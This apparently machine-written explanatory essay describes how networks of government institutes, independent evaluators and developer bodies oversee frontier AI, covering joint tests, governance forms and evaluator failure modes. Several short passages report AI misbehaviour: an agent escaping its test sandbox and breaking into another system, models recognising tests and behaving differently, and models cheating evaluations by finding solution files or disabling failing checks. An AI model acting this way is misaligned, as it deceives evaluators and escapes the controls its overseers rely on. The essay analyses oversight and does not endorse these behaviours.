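# Distributed Oversight Networks and Their Central Bodies in AI

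## What a distributed oversight network is

A distributed oversight network is a group of organisations that share an oversight task and coordinate by agreed rules or through a central body. The organisations are independent of one another. Each has its own management and staff, and none can dismiss another's director. Networks of this kind have for decades kept registers of software flaws, reviewed medical evidence and run parts of the internet's address system. Since 2023, several overlapping networks have formed around frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Government institutes, private evaluators and the AI companies each do part of the checking, and nobody is in charge of all of it.

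### Evaluation, audit and incident response

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed by Scale AI, an American data and testing company, and CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), the US government's AI testing centre. The questions are realistic but have a possible harmful use, since the process that makes a useful material may also make a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale's research lead was surprised that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Their readiness to answer did not rise with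 the likely benefit or fall with the risk.

A result like that describes the models. An audit checks whether the companies behind them keep their safety promises, using non-public information to compare a developer's claims and practices with a standard. If a company claims to protect its models from theft, for example, an auditor would read its security records, interview staff and compare what they do with the company's written policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes also giving auditors access to model internals, training processes and records of how the company allocates its computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord. Their commitments include independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence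 Force’*, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

Current practice falls some way short of a full audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They place the best current work at the lowest level and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

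Incident response means detecting, reporting, containing and investigating a harmful event. In the typical AI case in 2026, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) got out of its closed environment during a test and broke into someone else's computer system. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI, published ten voluntary practices for such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer following them would shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm containment before letting agents resume work, and notify the government.

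NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting runs one way, usually from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after the event. Incident response happens in real time and aims at containment and repair. The slides warn against assuming that a duty to report supplies the capacity to respond. This matters for a network because an organisation that forwards warnings efficiently may have nobody on its staff who could help contain an incident.

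### How a finding travels

A member, or spoke, is an organisation that does oversight work under its own management. The members coordinate through a central body, or hub, which may be a separate body that does no testing or may be one of the members. For instance, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models itself and also coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes.

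Suppose an evaluator testing a model before its release finds a phrasing that gets the model to explain a dangerous synthesis it should refuse. The evaluator records the wording, the model version and the test conditions, and tells the developer, who can start fixing the problem. It also sends the central body a report in an agreed format, perhaps leaving out the exact wording so that readers cannot reuse it. Staff at the central body check whether another member has already reported the same weakness, record it and alert the rest of the network. The other members then try the method on the models they can access. If two more models fail, their developers hear of it too, even if the first evaluator has no dealings with them.

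Most of the benefit of having a network comes from those last steps, when members extend a finding about one model to two others. The process can fail at any step. The evaluator's contract with the developer may forbid it from sharing anything, the central body may have nobody free to read the report, or the other members may lack access to the models they would need to test.

Actual cases have followed parts of this route. In 2024 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the result with its American counterpart, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The American institute planned to work with the British one when giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No central body coordinated the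 two institutes, but their governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together.

Two organisations can manage that way, but the number of agreements grows quickly as more join. If every pair among *n* organisations needs its own agreement, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so ten institutes would need 45. With a central body they would need ten, one for each member.

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three rivals were exchanging information through a central body, the industry non-profit Frontier Model Forum. The information concerned adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's model in breach of the owner's terms. Every company stood to lose money from this, and none had to confess a fault of its own. The exchange shows that competitors can use a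 common channel, but it is weaker evidence that they would use it to share reports that embarrassed them.

### The three groups that oversee AI

Government institutes are the best known. Besides UK AISI and CAISSI, there are institutes in Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and several other countries. Most can ask for a model, test it and advise the developer, but cannot compel a company to hand it over. Jackson notes that the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024 were not legally binding. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception. It can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, conduct its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

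Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how little even a well-funded institute can insist on. Bloomberg reported in September that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would have early access after all, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* calls the original instruction a request, but Britain could not override it either way. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

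The second group is independent evaluators. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. Evaluators can decline work and publish what their contracts allow, but they see non-public material only when a developer grants access. Brundage and colleagues write that bespoke contracts govern this access, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

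Developers also have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. It can circulate warnings among companies but has no part in mandatory incident reporting. The NIST slides list three subjects for its exchanges: weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats from people trying to access or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biology or cyberattacks. Because its members are the companies under oversight, the Forum can supply facts that outsiders lack, but it can hardly judge those companies.

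According to Rozen, a new White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If that becomes an enforceable rule, an American authority will gain a right to certain information after an incident, but not a right to test models beforehand.

### Why many organisations share the work

Expertise is scarce. To write and mark DualChem, Scale needed chemists who could judge whether an answer would help a weapon maker, and people who could run 30 models under comparable conditions. CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year could not pay for such a team in every field from virology to network security. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for the necessary skill, capacity and speed, and suggest subcontracting or consortia where a single auditing organisation lacks the expertise. Several of their co-authors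 have an interest in this conclusion because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, but the DualChem partnership suggests that it is right.

National jurisdiction divides the work further. The leading American models are sold worldwide, but a British or Japanese institute has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco. Other countries also cannot be sure that an American institute will test what worries them. In an essay on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the Atlantic Council points out that evaluation methods from a handful of countries may miss how a system performs in other languages and societies.

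People also distrust any single evaluator. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies wants them to evaluate their own work. Giving the whole task to one government wouldn't solve this, since that government may want its own country's companies to win or may prefer good news before an election. With several evaluators, one that softens its findings risks another publishing a different result from the same test.

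The argument for coordinating distributed oversight is that organisations that do not talk to each other repeat one another's tests and develop their own methods. When methods differ, nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the models or because of the tests. The Atlantic Council makes both complaints, and adds that organisations report AI incidents inconsistently, if at all, so countries learn little from one another's failures. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, likewise describes major scientific reviews of AI safety as "largely moving in isolation". She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together.

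Missed or disputed warnings are probably the most serious problem. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, and Fable 5, its safeguarded form. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the weakness behind it was narrow. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) compares the episode to a "pickup game" because the two sides had no standard process or shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. The companies also see a gap here. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share information about threats from AI agents.

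Most of this evidence is testimony from people who favour coordination, and counts of duplicated tests or lost warnings would be a useful addition. Some duplication is also replication, which science needs. If every member adopts the same test and the test has a blind spot, they will all miss the same danger. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent checks at once. Members could partly address this by agreeing on how to report results while remaining free to choose how they test. The Atlantic Council suggests something similar when it takes the internet as its model, with common standards and no single authority.

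### Networks, regulators and markets

A regulator can also have many offices and inspectors. The US road-safety agency crash-tests cars, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. If it opened test sites in five more cities, it would still be one organisation, because staff at every site would take orders from the same headquarters. In a market at the other extreme, each auditor deals only with its own client. A company that dislikes one auditor's draft can look for a more agreeable firm, which may never learn what the first one found. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent this.

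| | Regulator with branch offices | Distributed oversight network | Market of unconnected auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the staff | Headquarters | Each member | Each firm |
| Who learns of a finding | Headquarters, and anyone it chooses to inform | The developer, the central body and other members, as the rules provide | The client |
| Who settles a disagreement | Headquarters | The members, or the central body if they have given it that role | Nobody; the client picks the opinion it prefers |
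| What remains if the centre closes | Very little, since branches have no budget of their own | Members with their own staff, minus whatever the centre did for them | Everything, because there was no centre |

Some organisations fit more than one column. The EU's AI Office is a regulator at home and an ordinary member of the International Network abroad. Having many members is not enough to make an organisation a network. NIST's AI consortium, which companies and universities joined to advise on measurement standards, had grown to about 280 members by May 2026. But according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. By October the consortium had shown at least one sign of work. ExecutiveGov reports that one of its task groups commented on the new incident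 practices.

AI oversight may soon test the bottom row of the table. CAISSI belongs to the International Network and is a natural centre for evaluators in the United States. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the post still had no permanent holder in November. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will influence the findings, while others hope that it will bring the centre more prominence and money.

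Some of CAISSI's functions stopped, but it still helped write the October guidance on incidents, and its work with Scale produced a new test. The following sections cover which functions of each network survive when its centre loses its money, leaders, independence or members' trust.

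## The work of the central body and the forms it takes

A central body's role can range from only booking the meeting room and keeping the mailing list to deciding who belongs, which methods members use and who gets funding. Eight jobs are common, but few central bodies do all of them.

### Eight jobs a centre can hold

By admitting members, the central body tells outsiders whose results to take seriously. In February 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. If nobody handles admission, a competent newcomer has no quick way to prove itself, and an incompetent one can call itself an evaluator unchallenged.

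Setting methods means agreeing on how to test and how to report. The International Network (NAAIMES) finished its first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and on getting a model to show its full abilities. It deals mainly with tests that software can mark, and does not cover tests of agents or red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards. Members could keep using the guidance if the joint work stopped, but it would soon be out of date, and each institute would probably write its own rules for agents.

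A centre can also assign work. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members of the network have published on separate questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about priorities when time and money are short. This is a light form of assignment. A stronger centre might give biological risks to one member and cyberattacks to another. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, which proposes a joint body of developers and evaluators, lists poor allocation of effort among the field's main coordination problems. If no one assigns work, members are likely to test what they already know how to test, and some risks may go untested.

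Distributing money gives a centre more power than most of its other jobs. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum helping to start it. An evaluator paid from such a fund would depend less on the company it was testing. If the payments stopped, members with no other income would have to dismiss staff or ask developers for fees.

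A central body can pass on confidential information only if rivals trust it with their secrets. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a federation of secure hosts for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers could inspect prompts and test results that would be dangerous to publish. Researchers who could not share their evidence even in confidence would have to make weaker claims. When a confidential channel closes, members fall back on private contacts, and a warning reaches only the people known to whoever found the problem.

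The record of findings lists what someone tested, on which version of a model, and with what result. Vishwarupe and colleagues want papers to include a similar inventory of each safety claim, with its scope and the materials needed to check it. Damage to a record shows slowly because old entries stay readable, but two members may describe the same fault under different names, and nobody can tell whether a weakness found last year has been fixed.

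Settling disputes matters when two members test the same model and get different results. The central body might order a repeat test or appoint a reviewer from a third organisation. Without a procedure, both results stand and the developer can cite the one it prefers.

Finally, a centre can speak for the network. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST, the US standards agency, for separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose models. The Forum's member companies could have written individually, but NIST would then have had to reconcile their letters. If nobody speaks for a network, officials will probably listen to its largest member.

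Members could take over some of these jobs within weeks, though they would need more meetings. Dividing the work and answering a government consultation require little more than willing people. The money, the record and the confidential channel are harder to replace because they depend on a bank account, an archive and legal agreements that the members may not hold.

### Three forms of network governance

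*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) sets out the standard scheme for describing who runs a network, which has three forms. Under shared governance, the members make decisions together and have no separate office. In a lead-organisation network, one member coordinates the main activities and decisions, as a hospital may do for a group of local health services. In the third form, a separate body called a network administrative organisation exists only to govern the network. This body may be a single coordinator, or it may have a director, staff and a board that includes network members.

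Provan and Kenis argue that four conditions determine which form is likely to work.

| | Shared governance | Lead organisation | Separate administrative organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Widespread among members | Sparse, and centred on the leader | Moderately widespread, with members monitoring the administrator |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
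| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

In a lead-organisation network, each member needs a working relationship with the leader, but the members can be wary of one another. A separate administrator requires more trust among the members because they have to supervise it together. A lead-organisation network also needs less agreement on goals because the leader can decide when the members cannot, although Provan and Kenis doubt that a network that relies on this will last.

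Network-level skills are those the group needs but its members may not have, such as raising money, monitoring quality or resolving conflicts. A team of chemists can be excellent at testing models but have nobody who can negotiate a confidentiality agreement among five companies. An administrative organisation can hire someone to do this.

Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations. Beyond that, members either neglect the network's business or spend large amounts of time on it, because the number of links grows quickly. Without a centre, ten members need 45 links to connect with one another, and an eleventh adds ten more. With a centre, ten members need only ten links, or nine if the centre is itself one of the ten, and an eleventh adds one. But removing a separate centre leaves the members with no links unless they have kept some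 of their own, whereas a fully connected network of ten that loses one member still has 36 links.

Each form also involves three tensions, one of which is between efficiency and inclusion. Shared governance includes everyone, but people tire of meetings, and a few members may do most of the work. A lead organisation is quicker, but other members may lose interest if it puts its own needs first. An administrative organisation is a compromise that leans towards efficiency, and members may come to find it bureaucratic.

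Efforts to win acceptance from members (internal legitimacy) can also conflict with efforts to win it from outsiders (external legitimacy). A director who spends the year meeting ministers may win the network recognition while its members wonder what they gain from it. Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to do better with members and a lead organisation to do better with outsiders. Administrative organisations tend to focus on one group and then the other, sometimes switching only after a crisis.

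The last tension is between flexibility and stability. Members who govern together can change course quickly, while the two centralised forms are better at sustaining procedures for years. Networks therefore tend to move from shared governance to a centralised form, and seldom move back. Provan and Kenis think an administrative organisation is the least likely of the three forms to change once it is established.

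The paper did not test these propositions. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of empirical work that cites the paper, found that researchers had adopted its vocabulary but that the theory needed further development and testing. The scheme is more useful for describing an AI network than for predicting whether it will succeed.

### Where the AI networks fit

The International Network is closest to a lead-organisation network, because Britain is both a testing member and, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the coordinator. The network has ten members, more than Provan and Kenis recommend for shared governance. But Britain is a weaker leader than the kind they describe, because members develop the guidance together and Britain cannot order the Japanese or Canadian institute to run a test. Provan and Kenis allow for such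 mixtures, in which one organisation does some of the governing and the members do the rest.

The network has also made its goal easier to agree on. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now focuses on the science of measurement, which governments can support even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trust is more fragile, because part of the British institute's standing comes from its early access to American models, and the dispute over that access in autumn 2026 showed that Washington could interrupt it.

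The AI Evaluator Forum is harder to classify. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, describes it in the public launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*, as a collaborative network of independent evaluation organisations. Speakers at the launch included staff from METR, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the programme advertised a new standard for independent evaluations. Shared governance would suit a small group of specialists with similar problems. However, Transluce presented the launch, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum. If Transluce continues to lead, the Forum will look more like a lead-organisation network, which could be awkward if it ever had to judge a complaint about one of Transluce's evaluations.

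The Frontier Model Forum fits the administrative form best. It is legally separate from the AI companies that founded it, and it does not develop frontier models. Longterm Wiki lists it as a non-profit under 501(c)(6), an American tax category for business associations. Provan and Kenis note that commercial firms often choose a non-profit to administer their network. The Forum's four founding companies were few enough to share governance, so they more likely chose a separate administrator because they compete. They need somebody who can receive a warning from one company and pass it to the others without working for any of them.

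### Steering without command

These three bodies depend largely on persuasion. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of influence orchestration. An orchestrator enlists an independent organisation, called an intermediary, which voluntarily pursues a goal they share. Under delegation, a principal grants an agent authority to act on its behalf and can revoke that authority. The American centre's authorisation of Scale was closer to delegation. The International Network's guidance for outside evaluators is orchestration, because any evaluator may ignore it.

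An orchestrator influences intermediaries through the support it gives them. Material support, such as money or equipment, strengthens what an intermediary can do. What Abbott and colleagues call ideational support includes guidance, formal approval and political endorsement. Free software can provide some of both. NAAIMES mentions two evaluation tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, that come with many public benchmarks already installed. A new evaluator that adopts one saves a good deal of programming and will naturally begin with the benchmarks it includes.

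Abbott and colleagues expect the two arrangements to fail in different ways. A principal can hire the most capable agent, but the agent may neglect the task when unsupervised. An orchestrator has to choose organisations that share its aims, and these may not be able to achieve them. After the war in Kosovo, for example, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic groups that wanted reconciliation, but the groups had little political influence because they refused to take sides. An AI network could have the same trouble with a small non-profit that is eager to test models but lacks the computing power.

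A central body's support can also make members strong enough to do without it. European governments helped their domestic banks grow after the single market began in 1992, and many of the large banks later lobbied for European supervision instead of national supervision. Similarly, an evaluator that builds its reputation on a network's guidance may decide it no longer needs the network once it has enough paying clients.

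### When several evaluators miss the same fault

Suppose three evaluators test a model and each has a 60% chance of catching a certain fault. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so at least one catches it 93.6% of the time. This is a strong argument for having several evaluators.

Now suppose that a quarter of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause. Perhaps the developer gave all three a version of the model in which the fault could not appear. This is a common-cause failure, and engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model:

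P(all miss) = β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]ⁿ

Here *q* is the chance that one evaluator misses the fault, β is the share of those misses that have a common cause, and *n* is the number of evaluators. With *q* = 0.4, β = 0.25 and *n* = 3, the first term is 0.10 and the second is 0.3³, or 0.027. The chance that all three miss the fault is therefore 12.7%, so they catch it about 87% of the time. Two more evaluators would raise this to 89.8%. Adding evaluators can never raise it above 90%, because it shrinks only the second term.

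The model assumes that all the evaluators are equally good, that their misses are independent apart from the shared cause, and that the shared cause affects every one of them, though in practice it might affect only two of the three. It also assumes that β stays the same as evaluators join and that one correct finding is enough for the developer to act. The formula is an approximation for rare failures. A more exact calculation gives 86.7% for the three evaluators here, and the ceiling is still 90%. The 60% and the quarter are illustrative, so the example shows how shared causes limit a network but does not estimate how often today's evaluators miss things.

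Plausible shared causes are easy to find. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes reports of developers withholding details of models and demanding results at very short notice. Five evaluators with the same few days and the same restricted access may all miss a fault that takes a month to find. Several companies may also use the same testing contractor, as happened in the incidents of 2026. A model could also mislead all the evaluators if it recognised their tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly.

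Sharing results can also reduce independence. Under the 2025 arrangement with Scale, a company could test its model once and choose to send the results to AI safety institutes around the world. This saves everyone work, but if three institutes read the same report, the model has still been tested only once, and the chance of catching the fault in the example above remains 60%.

### The case for and against uniform methods

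The best argument for uniform methods is that people need to compare results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research on attacks that try to get past a model's safeguards. That research found that comparisons of success rates often relied on measurements that weren't comparable, and that the choice of measurement often explained the reported differences. If a minister reads that one model resisted 95% of attacks and another 80%, the gap may mostly reflect differences in how the two laboratories score attacks.

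Common rules also make it harder for a developer to seek out an easy test, and they help evaluators who are new to the work. The help to new evaluators can outweigh some loss of independence. Suppose a common method raises each evaluator's chance of catching the fault from 60% to 80%, but half of the remaining misses now have a shared cause. Three evaluators would catch the fault 89.9% of the time, compared with about 87% before. If three-quarters of the misses had a shared cause, the figure would fall to 85%. Whether a standard helps therefore depends on how much it improves each evaluator and how far it gives them the same blind spots. A network that checked only its members' individual accuracy could easily overlook these shared blind spots.

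Critics of uniform methods can point out that developers learn what a standard test contains. NAAIMES warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than they would on unfamiliar questions, and that automated marking may favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score over the ones evaluators want to measure. If the whole network uses the same marking software, all its evaluators will share that bias. NPR reports that outside evaluators are useful partly because they think of new ways to probe a system. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts a version of this point in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which counts methodological independence among the benefits of outside assessment.

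Members do not have to standardise everything, though. NAAIMES distinguishes between how evaluators obtain a model's answers and how they mark them. It wants marking to be comparable in every case, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that works well on one model may conceal another's abilities. Canada's institute takes a similar approach to reporting. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out general principles meant to make results comparable across developers, governments and independent researchers.

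It is still an open question how detailed the common rules should be. In an earlier discussion summarised by AISI, network members thought that report templates could be useful but noted that they would have to cover a wide range of evaluations. The evidence favours common terms, marking and reporting, perhaps with one short test that everyone runs so that members can check their results against each other. The test should be short so that an evaluator with only a week's access still has time for its own tests.

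## The international network of government AI institutes

Since 2024 governments have been trying to agree on common terms and methods for testing AI, mainly through the International Network. It grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, where governments issued a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. Ten government institutes and offices launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. China and India are not members, and Germany is represented only through the EU.

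### What the members promised

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as members then called it, listed four areas of work: advancing research, building common testing practices, looking for shared ways to interpret test results, and helping countries outside the network take part. The work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic tests.

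None of this is binding. Members "plan" or "intend" to do things, usually "as appropriate", and the statement has no voting rule, membership fee or penalty. An institute can skip a joint test or withhold a result without breaking a commitment. A stricter text would probably have been hard to sign because most of the institutes cannot make a company hand over a model, so they could hardly guarantee to share what they learned from one.

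The launch brought some money for research, but not for running the network. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* mentions more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text that AI produces. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, calls the United States the network's "inaugural chair". The network's first leader was therefore an institute with few staff of its own, in a country that was about to change its government.

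### Three joint tests

Members finished the first joint test just before the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. The institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented information that was not in a supplied text. Llama was convenient because anyone could download it, so nobody had to negotiate access. The aim was to learn how institutes in different countries should run a test together, not to judge whether the model was safe.

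The second exercise, in February 2025, had a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part. Developers do much of their safety work in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer the same request in Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on the multilingual part, with chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The participants assessed whether safeguards worked, how good the refusals were, and how well the evaluators performed. They gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts and found that safeguards varied in strength between languages and types of harm. The reliability of automated marking also varied.

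Much of the work went into making the answers comparable. The report includes guidelines for translators, criteria for judging answers and instructions for human markers. If the Korean team counted a polite but useless reply as a refusal and the French team did not, they would report different results for the same model behaviour. This exercise is the best example of work that the network can do but a single institute would struggle to do alone, because few institutes employ people who can judge a subtle answer in nine languages.

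The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the Singapore strand covered nine languages and used two models as agents and two others as judges of the agents' behaviour. Human markers then reviewed the same material.

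Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because they can reach a correct result through a bad process. ABC News quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written about evaluating agents, on an agent that books a flight. Checking whether it booked the right flight may not reveal a serious mistake it made along the way, so the evaluator has to read every step. That takes a long time, so institutes want models to do the first reading. But in the joint test, the human evaluators could look at the judge models' verdicts. People tend to move towards an answer they have already seen, so any agreement between the humans and the models may overstate how reliable the models are.

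The participants mainly wanted to understand the methodological problems before anyone tried a serious comparison, and said they were less interested in the test results or the models' abilities. This was sensible in mid-2025, when agent testing was new, but it means the three exercises provide little evidence about whether any leading commercial model is safe.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which recorded what each institute did in the network's three joint tests, found no later one published as of November 2026. Members may have tested models together in private, but the network's public work seems to have moved from running tests to writing guidance on how to run them.

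### The new name and the coordinator

Members next met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS conference. They confirmed the change of name, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the new role as "helping shape" efforts towards rigorous measurement. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said the focus would be supporting partners as they developed practical tests.

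The coordinator's role is modest. Its clearest duty is set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, which says that Britain as coordinator would lead the work of turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance. Organising the drafting can give the coordinator influence over what the guidance covers and when it appears, but the other members can reject the draft or ignore the result. The role does not include admitting or expelling members, assigning tests, spending common funds or ruling on disagreements between institutes.

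It is less clear what happened to the chair. The United States had been the first chair, but the British press release does not mention the chairmanship. "Coordinator" may be a more modest title for the same position, or the members may have decided they did not need a chair.

Britain had already been doing much of the work. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), written a month before the San Diego meeting, calls UK AISI the only well-resourced institute and says it led or co-led many of the network's activities. The appointment looks more like recognition of this work than a transfer of power from Washington to London.

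The American account of the same meeting has a different emphasis. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISSI, then called CAISI, founded the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISSI's own efforts. It does not mention the British coordinator, and the British press release does not name an American host. NIST also says CAISSI took part because it wanted technical practices that would promote innovation, "reflect American values", and counter authoritarian influence, which are reasons the 2024 mission statement would not have contained.

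A Kenyan official who wants safer chatbots in Kiswahili and an American official who wants US methods to become the world standard can both support a rule that evaluators report their margin of error. They would find it harder to agree on what to do about a bad result, but the network does not ask them to.

### The guidance of 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The points of agreement are mostly basic good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures.

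The members and the companies they consulted still differed on five open questions. One was whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability under test could lead to real-world harm. For example, a high score in chemistry would come with an explanation of how that ability might help somebody build a weapon and what else that person would need. Some outside evaluators use risk models, but participants pointed out that many tests on public benchmarks do not measure risk. The other four questions were what to test first when resources are short, what to publish and what to withhold, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

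The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. Britain had promised to lead this work, and Singapore, Canada and France wrote companion pieces on whole systems, disclosure and limited resources, respectively. According to AISI, France advises testers to start with the decision a test should inform, ask which results would change it, and run a less resource-intensive test first to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Canada argues for as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous biological datasets or working methods for bypassing safeguards.

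Members thus took on three of the five open questions. The two they left, risk models and report templates, are arguably the most likely to force a choice between members' existing practices. France can advise on setting priorities without telling Japan to change anything, but a common template would require at least one member to give up its own.

The main document includes practical advice on avoiding a mistake that NAAIMES counts among the most common and consequential in this kind of testing. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model performs well, and if they then report the score on the same questions, it will be too high. The document recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four to explore how the model behaves and 150 to adjust the prompts, then keep the remaining 46 unseen for the final score.

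It also warns that models can cheat by looking up the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or disabling a check they are failing. The suggested remedies include cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and having people or software read the record of what the model did.

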